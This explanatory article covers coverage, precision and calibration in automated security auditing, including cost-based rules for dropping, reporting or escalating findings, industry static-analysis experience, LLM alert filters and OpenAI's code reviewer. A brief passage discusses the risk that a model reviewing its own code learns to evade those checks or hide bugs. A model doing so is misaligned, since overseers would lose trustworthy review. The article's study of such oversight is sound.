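# Coverage and confidence in automated security auditing: which findings are dropped, reported or sent to a human reviewer

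## What coverage and confidence mean, and the three things that can happen to a finding

In an automated security audit, a program, rather than a person, searches software for exploitable mistakes. The program may be a static analyser, which compares source code with a set of rules without running it. It may also be an AI agent, which is a language model with tools for reading a codebase, running parts of it and testing possible attacks. Both produce a list of suspected flaws, called findings. Each finding is a candidate until a person or a program has checked it.

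No reviewer catches every flaw, and in practice all of them raise false alarms. The operator running the audit therefore has to choose how sure the reviewer must be before a suspicion counts. With a lower bar, the reviewer catches more flaws but takes up more of people's time. The operator also has to choose whether to drop each finding, so that no person sees it, report it as it stands to the maintainers, who are responsible for the software, or escalate it to a person who checks it first.

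A finding is, at minimum, an entry in a results file. GitHub's *SARIF support* describes the usual format, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), as a series of result objects, one per alert, each with a rule and a place in the code. AI reviewers add much more detail. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists what the company records about a flaw found by its Claude models: the location, the class of bug, severity ratings, a description, steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the proof of concept, which is an input or program that triggers the flaw and so shows that it exists. In Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a code-scanning product, each finding also has a confidence rating. SARIF also has a value, "review", for findings that need a human reviewer. In a 2019 mailing-list discussion at OASIS, the standards body behind the format, members reserved it for results that a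 person must look at before anyone can call them violations.

### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

An example program has 1,220 functions (named blocks of code), 20 of which are flawed. The reviewer flags 40 functions, of which 16 are flawed and 24 are clean. Its coverage, or recall, is the share of real flaws it reports (16 out of 20, or 80%). Its precision is the share of its reports that are real (16 out of 40, or 40%). Its false-positive rate is the share of clean functions it flags (24 out of 1,200, or 2%).

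Here 60% of the reports are false, but the false-positive rate is 2%. The first figure is a share of all reports, while the second is a share of all functions that have no vulnerability. Some dashboards label precision the "true-positive rate", but *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) uses that term for recall, as most statisticians do. The false-positive rate also depends on what is counted as an item. If the items were lines of code instead of functions, the same 24 false alarms would give a rate of a tiny fraction of a percent, while precision would stay at 40%.

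Most reviewers have a threshold that can be set to report more or less readily. Each setting gives one pair of recall and false-positive rate, called the reviewer's operating point, which is 80% and 2% in this example. Plotting the pairs for every setting gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. As Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, this curve has the same two ends for any detector, because both rates are zero when it flags nothing and 100% when it flags everything. Anyone can therefore raise a tool's recall by lowering its threshold. A better tool has higher recall at the same false-positive rate, and a count of flaws found doesn't show whether a tool is better or only has a lower threshold.

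### Why a low false-positive rate still gives a list of mostly false findings

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are flawed and 9,900 are clean. At a loose setting, the reviewer has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it reports 0.80 × 100 = 80 real flaws and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. At a strict setting, its recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is 1%, so it reports 50 real flaws and 99 false ones. Each finding takes a person 30 minutes to check.

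| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Real findings | 80 | 50 |
| False findings | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 14% | 34% |
| Hours of checking | about 288 | about 75 |

At the loose setting, the reviewer wrongly flags only one clean function in twenty, but about six out of seven findings are false because clean functions outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1.

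Loosening the setting adds 426 findings, 30 of them real, and 213 hours of checking, or about 7 hours per extra flaw. That figure is more useful for deciding whether to loosen the setting than the loose setting's average of about 3.6 hours per real flaw. The average is lower because it includes 50 flaws that the strict setting would have caught anyway, at 1.5 hours each.

The absence of a flag from the reviewer is also less informative than it looks. Of the 9,851 functions that the strict setting leaves unflagged, 99.5% are clean, but 99% of all the functions were clean before the audit began, and half of the flaws are still among the unflagged functions.

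Axelsson made the same calculation for intrusion detection, the search for attacks in a computer system's logs, where the imbalance is far worse. He imagined a small site producing a million log records a day, with two attacks a day that touch ten records each, so only 20 records in a million are signs of an attack. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson had no measurements of how people respond to mostly false alarms, but he believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even when there was time to look into each one.

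### Confidence and calibration

A reviewer can attach a confidence to each finding instead of applying one setting to all of them. Confidence is the probability, stated or implied, that a finding is real. It is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed share of findings that are real. If a reviewer rates 200 findings at 80% and 160 of them are real, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 90 are real, it is overconfident.

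*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) measures calibration in several ways, including two common ones, expected calibration error and the Brier score. To calculate expected calibration error, the study sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Zero is perfect, and a model that always gives 100% confidence but is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.8. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0.

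Calibration alone is not enough for sorting findings. In the loose setting, 14% of the 575 findings are real, so a reviewer that rated every finding at 14% would have a calibration error close to zero, but nobody could use its ratings to decide which to check first. The Brier score penalises ratings that don't separate real findings from false ones, so it makes sense to look at both measures.

Siddiq and colleagues had three language models write 36,000 code samples and rate the security of their own code. Overconfidence was common, though rating one's own code is a different task from auditing someone else's. Calibration was worse on realistic repositories than on self-contained programs. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the study is more useful as a reason to measure calibration than as an estimate of how bad it is now.

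### The two-threshold rule

Once a finding has a usable probability p of being real, we can choose among the three outcomes by comparing their expected losses. Let V be the loss from missing a real flaw, minus the effort that fixing it would have taken. Let h be the loss from spending a reviewer's time on a check, and a the loss from acting on a false finding, which includes a maintainer's wasted time, some goodwill and perhaps a needless patch. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

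Dropping the finding costs pV on average, because the loss arises only if the flaw is real. Reporting it unchecked costs (1 − p)a, because the waste arises only if it is false. Escalating it costs h whatever p is, since the check settles the matter. It follows that:

- dropping is cheaper than escalating when pV < h, that is, when p < h/V;
- reporting unchecked is cheaper than escalating when (1 − p)a < h, that is, when p > 1 − h/a;
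- in between, a human check is the cheapest of the three.

Suppose a check costs $60 (half an hour at $120 an hour), a missed flaw $6,000 and a false report $300. The thresholds are then 60/6,000 = 0.01 and 1 − 60/300 = 0.8.

| Probability that the finding is real | Cost of dropping | Cost of reporting unchecked | Cost of escalating | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $30 | $298.50 | $60 | drop |
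| 0.07 | $420 | $279 | $60 | escalate |
| 0.5 | $3,000 | $150 | $60 | escalate |
| 0.9 | $5,400 | $30 | $60 | report |

Because a missed flaw costs a hundred times as much as a check, the lower threshold is so low that a finding with a 98% chance of being a false alarm is still worth half an hour of a reviewer's time. On average, 7% of the 426 extra findings from the loose setting are real, so at these prices they are well worth checking. Finding each real flaw takes about seven hours of work and costs about $850, while missing one costs $6,000.

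The middle zone exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires h < aV/(a + V), or about $286 here. Pietraszek derives the same limit. If a check costs more than that, escalation is never the cheapest choice, and a single threshold remains at p = a/(a + V), or about 0.048. Every finding above it is reported unchecked, even one with a 90% chance of being false. This result depends heavily on a, which an organisation will set too low if it counts only its own costs and not those of the maintainers who receive its reports.

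V differs from flaw to flaw, so a mistake about severity can do as much damage as a mistake about confidence. A flaw that would cost $60,000 is worth checking once p reaches 0.001, while one that would cost $600 is worth checking only once p reaches 0.1. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a language model that assigns low severity to a flaw that leaked administrators' credentials in plain text, because the evidence was in the narrative part of the record and not in the structured field. With p at 0.05, that wrong grade would be enough to get the finding dropped instead of sent to a human reviewer.

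### When the review queue is full

All of this assumes that someone is free to do the check. One person working 40 hours a week can check 80 findings, so the 575 from the loose setting would take about seven weeks. If the team scans again every month and gets a similar number of new findings, the backlog never clears. Each check then uses $60 of a person's time and also delays or displaces the check of another finding, which may be a real flaw that stays exploitable in the meantime.

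That extra cost belongs in h. If the queue adds $120 to each check, the effective cost is $180, which raises the lower threshold from 0.01 to 0.03 and reduces the upper one from 0.8 to 0.4. A finding with a 2% chance of being real, which would have been checked when the queue was empty, is now dropped, and one with a 50% chance is reported unchecked. As the queue grows further, the range of findings worth checking narrows towards 0.048, where dropping a finding and reporting it unchecked cost the same and a check saves the most. An organisation that refuses to report anything unchecked can only make room in the queue by dropping more findings.

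Pietraszek treats limited review capacity as a limit on the fraction of findings that can go to a person. If findings arrive at a rate c and people can check them at a lower rate m, that fraction is at most m/c. The task is to find the pair of thresholds with the lowest loss from errors within that limit, which generally takes a numerical search.

A fixed ceiling still doesn't adjust to changes in workload. Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem on social platforms in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook, for example, reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds, removing posts above the upper one, keeping those below the lower one and sending the rest to reviewers. The queue overflows in busy periods, so reviews come late. When it is quiet, reviewers have time to check posts outside the middle band,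 some of which are misclassified, but they never receive them.

Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the loss from the delay that review would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. Their expected loss also accounts for how much posts of the same type vary, so reviewers spend time on unpredictable cases as well as those near the boundary. The parallel with security is fairly close, since a flaw is a danger for as long as it stays in the code, just as a harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up.

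### The reject option and learning to defer

The theory behind the two thresholds goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which sets out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, meaning decline to classify it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for two classes. Every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c, which is less than 0.5. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, no if it is below c, and otherwise rejects the input. With c = 0.2, it rejects any input whose probability of yes is between 0.2 and 0.8.

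Putting V = a = 1 and h = c into the formulas for findings gives exactly these thresholds, and the limit aV/(a + V) becomes 0.5. The band in security is lopsided only because a missed flaw costs so much more than a false report. Medicine has a version of the same rule. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* recounts, Pauker and colleagues described in 1980 a lower threshold, below which a doctor neither tests nor treats, and an upper one, above which the doctor treats without testing. *Classification of intrusion detection alerts using abstaining classifiers* brought the reject option to security alerts, on the assumption that human analysts review most of them promptly. (Writers on the reject option often use "coverage" for the share of cases that the machine decides by itself, which has nothing to do with recall.)

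Chow's rule needs a penalty for each rejection, and people often have no good figure for it. In Pietraszek's simulations, the assumed penalty had a large effect on how many cases the system passed on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) discusses an alternative that doesn't need this figure. The operator sets the error rate they will tolerate among the cases the machine decides, then looks for the classifier that rejects the fewest cases while meeting it. For a security team, this might mean setting the share of false reports that maintainers will put up with. That share is often easier to agree on than the dollar cost of a missed flaw, but it doesn't limit how many real flaws the team may drop.

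The reject option also assumes that the person who receives the rejected cases handles them all equally well. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the decision to pass on a case depends on how well that person is likely to handle it. In the paper's example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example, as it would be for someone who is never wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to train the classifier together with the component that decides when to defer.

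*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the rule in its simplest form, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the checker is always right, this rule sends every finding to a person, and only the cost of checking, h, prevents that. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) criticizes standard methods for a related problem, which is that they assign every case to one fraud analyst if that analyst is better than all the others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) builds limits on each person's workload into the method.

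The two-threshold rule therefore assumes that the checker is always right and that p is calibrated. Real checkers make mistakes, and each mistake adds part of V or a back to the cost of escalating. Poor calibration leads to wrong decisions at both thresholds. Suppose a reviewer rates a finding at 0.9 when such findings are real only 60% of the time. The rule reports it unchecked at an expected cost of $120, when a check would have cost $60. Such errors are most likely on unfamiliar material. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data, where a model may be inaccurate for lack of examples. An unusual codebase can contain many cases of the second kind.

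At the upper threshold, such an error eventually comes to light because a maintainer receives the false report and complains. At the lower threshold, nobody looks at the dropped finding again, so the people who set the threshold never learn of the mistake. For example, dropping a finding rated at 0.005 whose true probability is 0.03 costs $180, while checking it would have cost $60.

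## Static analysers at Google and Facebook

Companies that check their code with static analysers had to choose between coverage and precision long before AI reviewers existed. For example, to check that a program releases every lock it acquires, a static analyser traces the paths the program could take after each call to `lock()` and flags any path with no later call to `unlock()`.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether a given error will ever occur. Static analysers therefore approximate what a program can do. Many of them both raise false alarms, by including behaviour that could never happen, and miss flaws, by leaving out behaviour that could.

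Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, describe a small Java program that triggers a false alarm. The program stores a user's input under one key of a table and harmless text under another, then uses the harmless text in a system command. Two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, warn that an attacker could control the command, because they don't track which value belongs to which key. An analyser is "sound" if it accounts for every possible behaviour of a program. Within its assumptions, a sound analyser never misses an error of the kind it looks for, but it tends to raise a great many false alarms on large programs.

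### Why Coverity's customers ignored noisy tools

Coverity began selling a static analyser in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) report in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that the company deliberately gave up soundness. The analyser skipped code that caused too many false alarms, in extreme cases whole files.

In Coverity's experience, a tool easily ran into trouble once more than 30% of its reports were false. People ignored it, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Developers who no longer trusted the tool labelled complicated reports as false, which lowered their trust further. Real errors could start the same cycle if developers didn't understand them. The first few reports mattered most, and three false ones in a row could be enough to put people off. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports from its stable checkers,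 or a precision above 80%. When it had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs, as OpenAI later did with its AI code reviewer.

This choice reduced coverage. For many years Coverity left out checkers for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. The company could find these errors easily enough, but left the checkers out because it couldn't explain the errors to many of its users. Customers and toolmakers seldom notice what a tool misses. For example, a bug made the early research version of Coverity's tool ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

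Better coverage could even look like a failure. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors the tool had found when an upgrade raised the total to 3,600. The manager was furious because his team's work seemed undone and because the old version had missed so many errors.

The 30% figure is a rule of thumb from sales and support. Bessey and colleagues give no data on how trust changes with precision.

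### Google's limit on false alarms

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's failures with FindBugs, an analyser for Java. Few developers visited the dashboard where its findings first appeared. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Many of the rest were real bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix.

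Google then built Tricorder, a platform that posts findings as comments during code review, when a colleague examines a change before it enters the codebase. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any report that a developer chooses not to act on. This includes a report of a real fault that the developer doesn't understand and ignores, but not a mistaken report that still leads the developer to make the suggested change. Google's book chapter on static analysis gives the example of a check that flags `contains` on a hash table, because programmers who write it often mean `containsKey`. Even a programmer who did mean to look for a value can make the code clearer by writing `containsValue`, which does the same thing.

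Google allowed no effective false positives from checks that stop code from compiling, and up to 10% effective false positives from checks that comment in code review. The 2018 article says that its first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies.

Before launching an analyser, the team ran it on existing code and checked a sample of its findings by hand. After launch, it counted clicks on three buttons and calculated a not-useful rate:

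"Not useful" ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

In 2015, a rate of 10% put an analyser on probation. Above 25%, the team could switch it off immediately, but usually worked with the author on a fix instead. By 2018, the team disabled any analyser above 10% until its author had improved it. The team rarely had to disable one permanently, but authors sometimes removed the noisiest sub-checks, so the analyser no longer reported any real bugs those sub-checks would have found.

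The overall rate was about 5% of clicks, not of findings, in 2014. Each day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, reviewers clicked "Please fix" about 716 times, and developers clicked "Not useful" about 48 times. Most of the other findings were on unchanged lines, and the review tool hid those findings by default. Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone saw. A finding that a developer reads and ignores is by definition an effective false positive, but it doesn't affect the rate.

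Developers' clicks could also be wrong. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week a developer complained that the check was mistaken, but it was right every time. The team reworded the message and the complaints stopped.

### Infer and Zoncolan at Facebook

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two analysers that follow data and program state across many functions. Infer checks mobile apps and server code for crashes, concurrency errors and other bugs. Zoncolan checks more than 100 million lines of code behind the website for security and privacy flaws.

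At first, Infer ran overnight and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the findings to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. The team then ran Infer on each code change and posted its findings during review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and the share of false alarms were the same. Developers explained that the overnight findings forced them to switch tasks and often concerned code they had nothing to do with.

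So a tool could meet Coverity's target and still have no effect. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since the first batch was small and the review comments covered only problems the change had just introduced. Google's surveys showed a similar pattern, though. Developers considered 74% of the issues flagged at compile time to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already checked in. This is partly because testing and review had already caught many of the worse errors in the older code.

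Where a Zoncolan finding went depended on how reliable its category had proved. The team first ran a new rule on the whole codebase and put every alarm on a master list for security engineers to search and triage. When the engineers found a false alarm, the developers refined the rule. After extensive testing, the team could promote the category to run on every code change, and about a third of categories had reached that stage. For the most reliable of these, Zoncolan commented on the change for its author to fix. For the others, the alarm went to the security engineer on call, who could block the change. Alarms that met neither standard stayed on the master list.

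This is close to the two-threshold rule, except that confidence applies to a category of findings rather than to each finding, and low-confidence findings go into a searchable master list instead of being discarded. In six months, Zoncolan's alarms during code review prevented 211 severe security bugs, and the master list led to another 122. If Facebook had discarded the findings that weren't good enough for code review, it could have missed up to 122 of these 333 bugs, or 37%.

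Engineers acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings, and the tool accounted for 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected. The company also counted about 11 misses, which were vulnerabilities in a category Zoncolan already covered that were found some other way, such as through a report from an outside researcher. The count excludes flaws that nobody found or that fell outside Zoncolan's categories. Distefano and colleagues make no claim about the overall rate of misses.

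### What a limit on false alarms leaves out

Google's limit protects developers' attention, and Coverity's experience suggests that this is worth doing. But it doesn't limit how many flaws the analyser misses. An analyser that reports 10% of the flaws present and one that reports 90% can both have a not-useful rate of 5%. Researchers often don't measure misses either. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found 182 papers whose only statistical evidence that a tool could find vulnerabilities was a count. Only 39 papers measured recall.

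A single limit also takes no account of what a missed flaw costs. Suppose a rule produces 100 findings and only 20 are real, so the 10% limit disables it. Checking all 100 at $60 each costs $6,000. If each real finding is a minor bug that would have cost $100, the checks prevent only $2,000 in losses and the team should disable the rule. If each is a vulnerability that would have cost $6,000, the checks prevent $120,000 in losses and the team should keep it.

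Some of Tricorder's other policies made this worse for rare but serious flaws. The team removed all severity ratings and wanted each warning to occur often enough to be noticeable. However, Google also showed noisier results in its code browser, where dedicated teams could sift through them and specialists vetted some security and privacy findings. Facebook openly accepted more false alarms for security bugs than for other bugs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes leaving more of the choice to users, through an adjustable sensitivity setting and published false-positive rates for each rule.

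### Language models as filters for analyser alerts

Static analysers still produce many false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites earlier work in which more than 76% of security warnings could be irrelevant to real vulnerabilities, while developers expected no more than 15–20% to be false. A language model can read each alert with the surrounding code and discard those it classifies as false, so fewer reach a person.

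Several 2026 studies also measured how many real flaws such filters discard. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 alerts from an in-house analyser at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Xiong and Zhang tested agents on a benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs and on two samples of 50 alerts from real projects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware.

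| Study and filter | Alerts from | False alarms removed | Real flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, best method, four models | Tencent | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | Java benchmark | about 94% | 22% |
| Xiong and Zhang, GPT-5 agent | real Java projects | 93% (28 of 30) | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Xiong and Zhang, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | real C and C++ projects | 95% (21 of 22) | 4% (1 of 28) |
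| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 decides | Android drivers | about 73–82% | 28–45% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helps a sound analyser decide | Android drivers | 64% | 0% (0 of 40) |

At Tencent, one developer checks every alert, and a second rechecks those the first dismissed. This second review is unusual because it covers findings that would otherwise be dropped. Each alert takes 10 to 20 minutes in all. With Claude Opus 4, the best method would discard about 321 of the 433 alerts, saving roughly 54 to 107 hours, but about 13 of the discarded alerts would be real bugs. That is 4 to 8 hours saved for each real bug lost, which is not worthwhile if the bug is a serious vulnerability. None of the four models reached the 90% recall that the company expects with this method. Du and colleagues conclude that the method could replace one round of review but that people still need to do some of the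 checking.

The loss for a particular type of flaw can be far from the average. In Xiong and Zhang's benchmark, the agent wrongly dismissed between 0% and 2.4% of the real flaws in five injection categories, in which an attacker's input ends up in a command, query or web page. But it dismissed 77% of real weak-cryptography flaws and 85% of real weak-hashing flaws, often treating them as departures from best practice rather than vulnerabilities. A team could let this agent discard injection alerts but have a person review every cryptography alert.

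The GPT-5 result shows that reporting only the false alarms removed is misleading. Xiong and Zhang's abstract gives the 93% figure, but the same agent also discarded two thirds of the real vulnerabilities in the sample. A DeepSeek agent removed only 12 of the 31 false alarms but kept all 19 real vulnerabilities. These samples are small, and one person labelled most of the Java alerts.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. In the Tencent study, an older detector, LineVul, labelled every alert false and scored 76% because 76% of the alerts were false. In the kernel study, the filters that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the filter that lost no bugs. These figures do not measure how far a model simply followed the analyser's evidence, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines.

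Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. A model can confirm a bug by finding one way to trigger it, but to dismiss an alert safely, it has to rule out every way. Li and colleagues describe a driver that uses a number from the user to control writes to a 16-slot array, after checking that the number is no greater than 16. The number is 64 bits long, and a large negative value passes the check but becomes 17 when the program cuts it to 32 bits, so the driver writes past the end of the array. An earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had overlooked this bug.

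Their system, EVIDENT, doesn't let the model decide whether to discard a warning. The model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the relevant part of the driver, and a sound analyser examines it. The harness could hide a bug, for example by assuming that the user's number is always between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore makes the harness allow every value that the number's type permits, and checks that the suspect code is still reachable. It keeps a warning unless the harness passes these checks and the analyser proves that the error can't occur in it. *QASecClaw* (2026) applies a simpler form of this precaution, keeping a whole batch of findings whenever the call to the model fails.

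With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to check, including all 40 real bugs. Because the sample had only 40 bugs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The developers debugged the harness checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model, so the system may perform worse on new code.

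## OpenAI's code reviewer

An AI code reviewer reads a change to the code and writes its own findings as comments for the developer, whereas the language-model filters tested at Tencent and elsewhere sort alerts that a static analyser has already raised. OpenAI trained the models behind Codex, its coding agent, to do this kind of review, and chose precision over recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe accepting "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust". They reason, much as Coverity did, that people bypass a slow or noisy tool and so lose its protection.

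The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a codebase. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as all of OpenAI's own. It looks for bugs in general, but a developer can ask it to focus on security.

### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI wants the reviewer to make the comments that maximise this quantity, where p is the probability that the comment is correct:

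p × (cost saved) − (verification cost) − (1 − p) × (false-alarm cost)

The first term is the expected benefit of catching the bug now and not later. The second is the author's time spent checking the comment, which is lost whether or not the comment is right. The third is the expected damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless change or some lost trust. A comment is worth making if the total is above zero, which means that p must be higher than:

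(verification cost + false-alarm cost) ÷ (cost saved + false-alarm cost)

If catching a bug saves 10 hours, and checking a comment and recovering from a false alarm each take half an hour, the break-even confidence is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 0.5), or about 0.095. A comment with a 90% chance of being wrong is therefore still just worth making. Since the code's author checks every comment, the formula has only one threshold, between making no comment and having a human check one. If false alarms did no damage beyond the time spent checking, this threshold would be the lower one in the two-threshold rule.

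The result depends heavily on how much the bug matters and how much harm a false alarm does. In this table, checking always takes half an hour.

| What the comment points out | Hours saved if it is right | Break-even, false alarm costs 0.5 hours | Break-even, false alarm costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style problem | 0.25 | never worth making | never worth making |
| Minor bug | 2 | 40% | 79% |
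| Ordinary bug | 10 | 9.5% | 37% |
| Severe vulnerability | 500 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Most of these thresholds are lower than a policy of high precision would suggest. The break-even on the ordinary bug would reach 50% only if a false alarm did as much harm as losing nine hours. Lost trust might be that harmful, since three false reports in a row could put off Coverity's users. But that harm would depend on how many false alarms the code's author had already seen, and the formula weighs each comment separately. Trębacz and colleagues do not quantify the losses and call their balance "an opinionated guess".

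The same formula supports commenting on a severe vulnerability even at very low confidence, so a single cut-off for all bugs would have the same weakness as Google's limit. OpenAI does let developers change the balance, through custom instructions or a guidance file for AI agents that can apply to a whole repository or one package. A team could therefore ask for high recall on its login code and keep the default elsewhere.

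Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes another reviewer that favours precision. All of the specialist agents review any change to security-sensitive files, but Cloudflare instructs the security agent not to flag "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions". An unlikely precondition reduces the expected benefit of reporting a flaw, but a severe enough flaw can still be worth reporting.

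### The earlier trade-off in CriticGPT

OpenAI had already measured the tradeoff between finding more bugs and reporting bugs that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, partly by whether they mentioned the inserted bug, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to produce the kind of critiques they rated highly.

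CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

The team could adjust this balance without retraining. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques, scored each with a model of the human ratings, and added a bonus for every passage that the critique flagged. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which covered more of the serious problems but also contained more false or trivial claims. Critiques that contractors edited from a CriticGPT draft contained fewer invented bugs than equally comprehensive critiques from the model alone. McAleese and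 colleagues didn't know which balance was best for training, because repeating the whole training process at each setting was too expensive.

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code without access to a wider repository. Trębacz worked on both CriticGPT and the later code reviewer, and she and her colleagues consider the CriticGPT research unsuitable for deployment.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI can trade precision for recall in its Codex reviewer by changing only the instructions. Telling the model to share as many findings as possible gives high recall and low precision, while asking for only the most critical and certain problems gives low recall and high precision. But GPT-5.1-Codex with access to the repository had both higher recall and higher precision than GPT-5.

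Most earlier automated reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but the model can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further. In OpenAI's tests for *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects and judged fewer of the trained model's comments incorrect or unimportant.

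Such ratings are uncertain. Trębacz said in a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on other people's code. She once needed an hour to discover that a comment on her own code was right, after first thinking it was wrong. If every check took an hour, the break-even confidence for the 10-hour bug would rise from 9.5% to 14%.

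In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks. They take the similar rates as evidence that oversight hasn't weakened much. This evidence is fairly weak, because if the model got better at hiding bugs, the reviewer would make fewer comments, but authors could still act on 46% of them.

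A separate experiment measured recall on bugs in OpenAI's codebase that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The team varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to find them. Even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. Extra computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently lower on code that Codex had written than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the available computation decreased. A company that uses less computation for review while letting AI write more of its code would lose coverage for both reasons. Recall across all bugs is probably lower than in this test, because the test included only bugs that an AI reviewer had already found.

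### Why a checker used in training should flag more

OpenAI also uses automated checks while training models to write code, and it wants those checks to over-flag. The formula helps explain the difference. During training, no author stops work to examine each objection, so the verification cost is close to zero and a single false alarm does little harm. A missed bug can do much more damage, because the training then rewards the model for code that contains it. If the verification cost is zero and a false alarm counts as three minutes lost, the break-even for the 10-hour bug falls to about 0.5%.

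A checker used in training can also have extra information about the task that specifies what the code is supposed to do. A deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intention from incomplete descriptions and local conventions, and many of its false alarms come from inferring it incorrectly.

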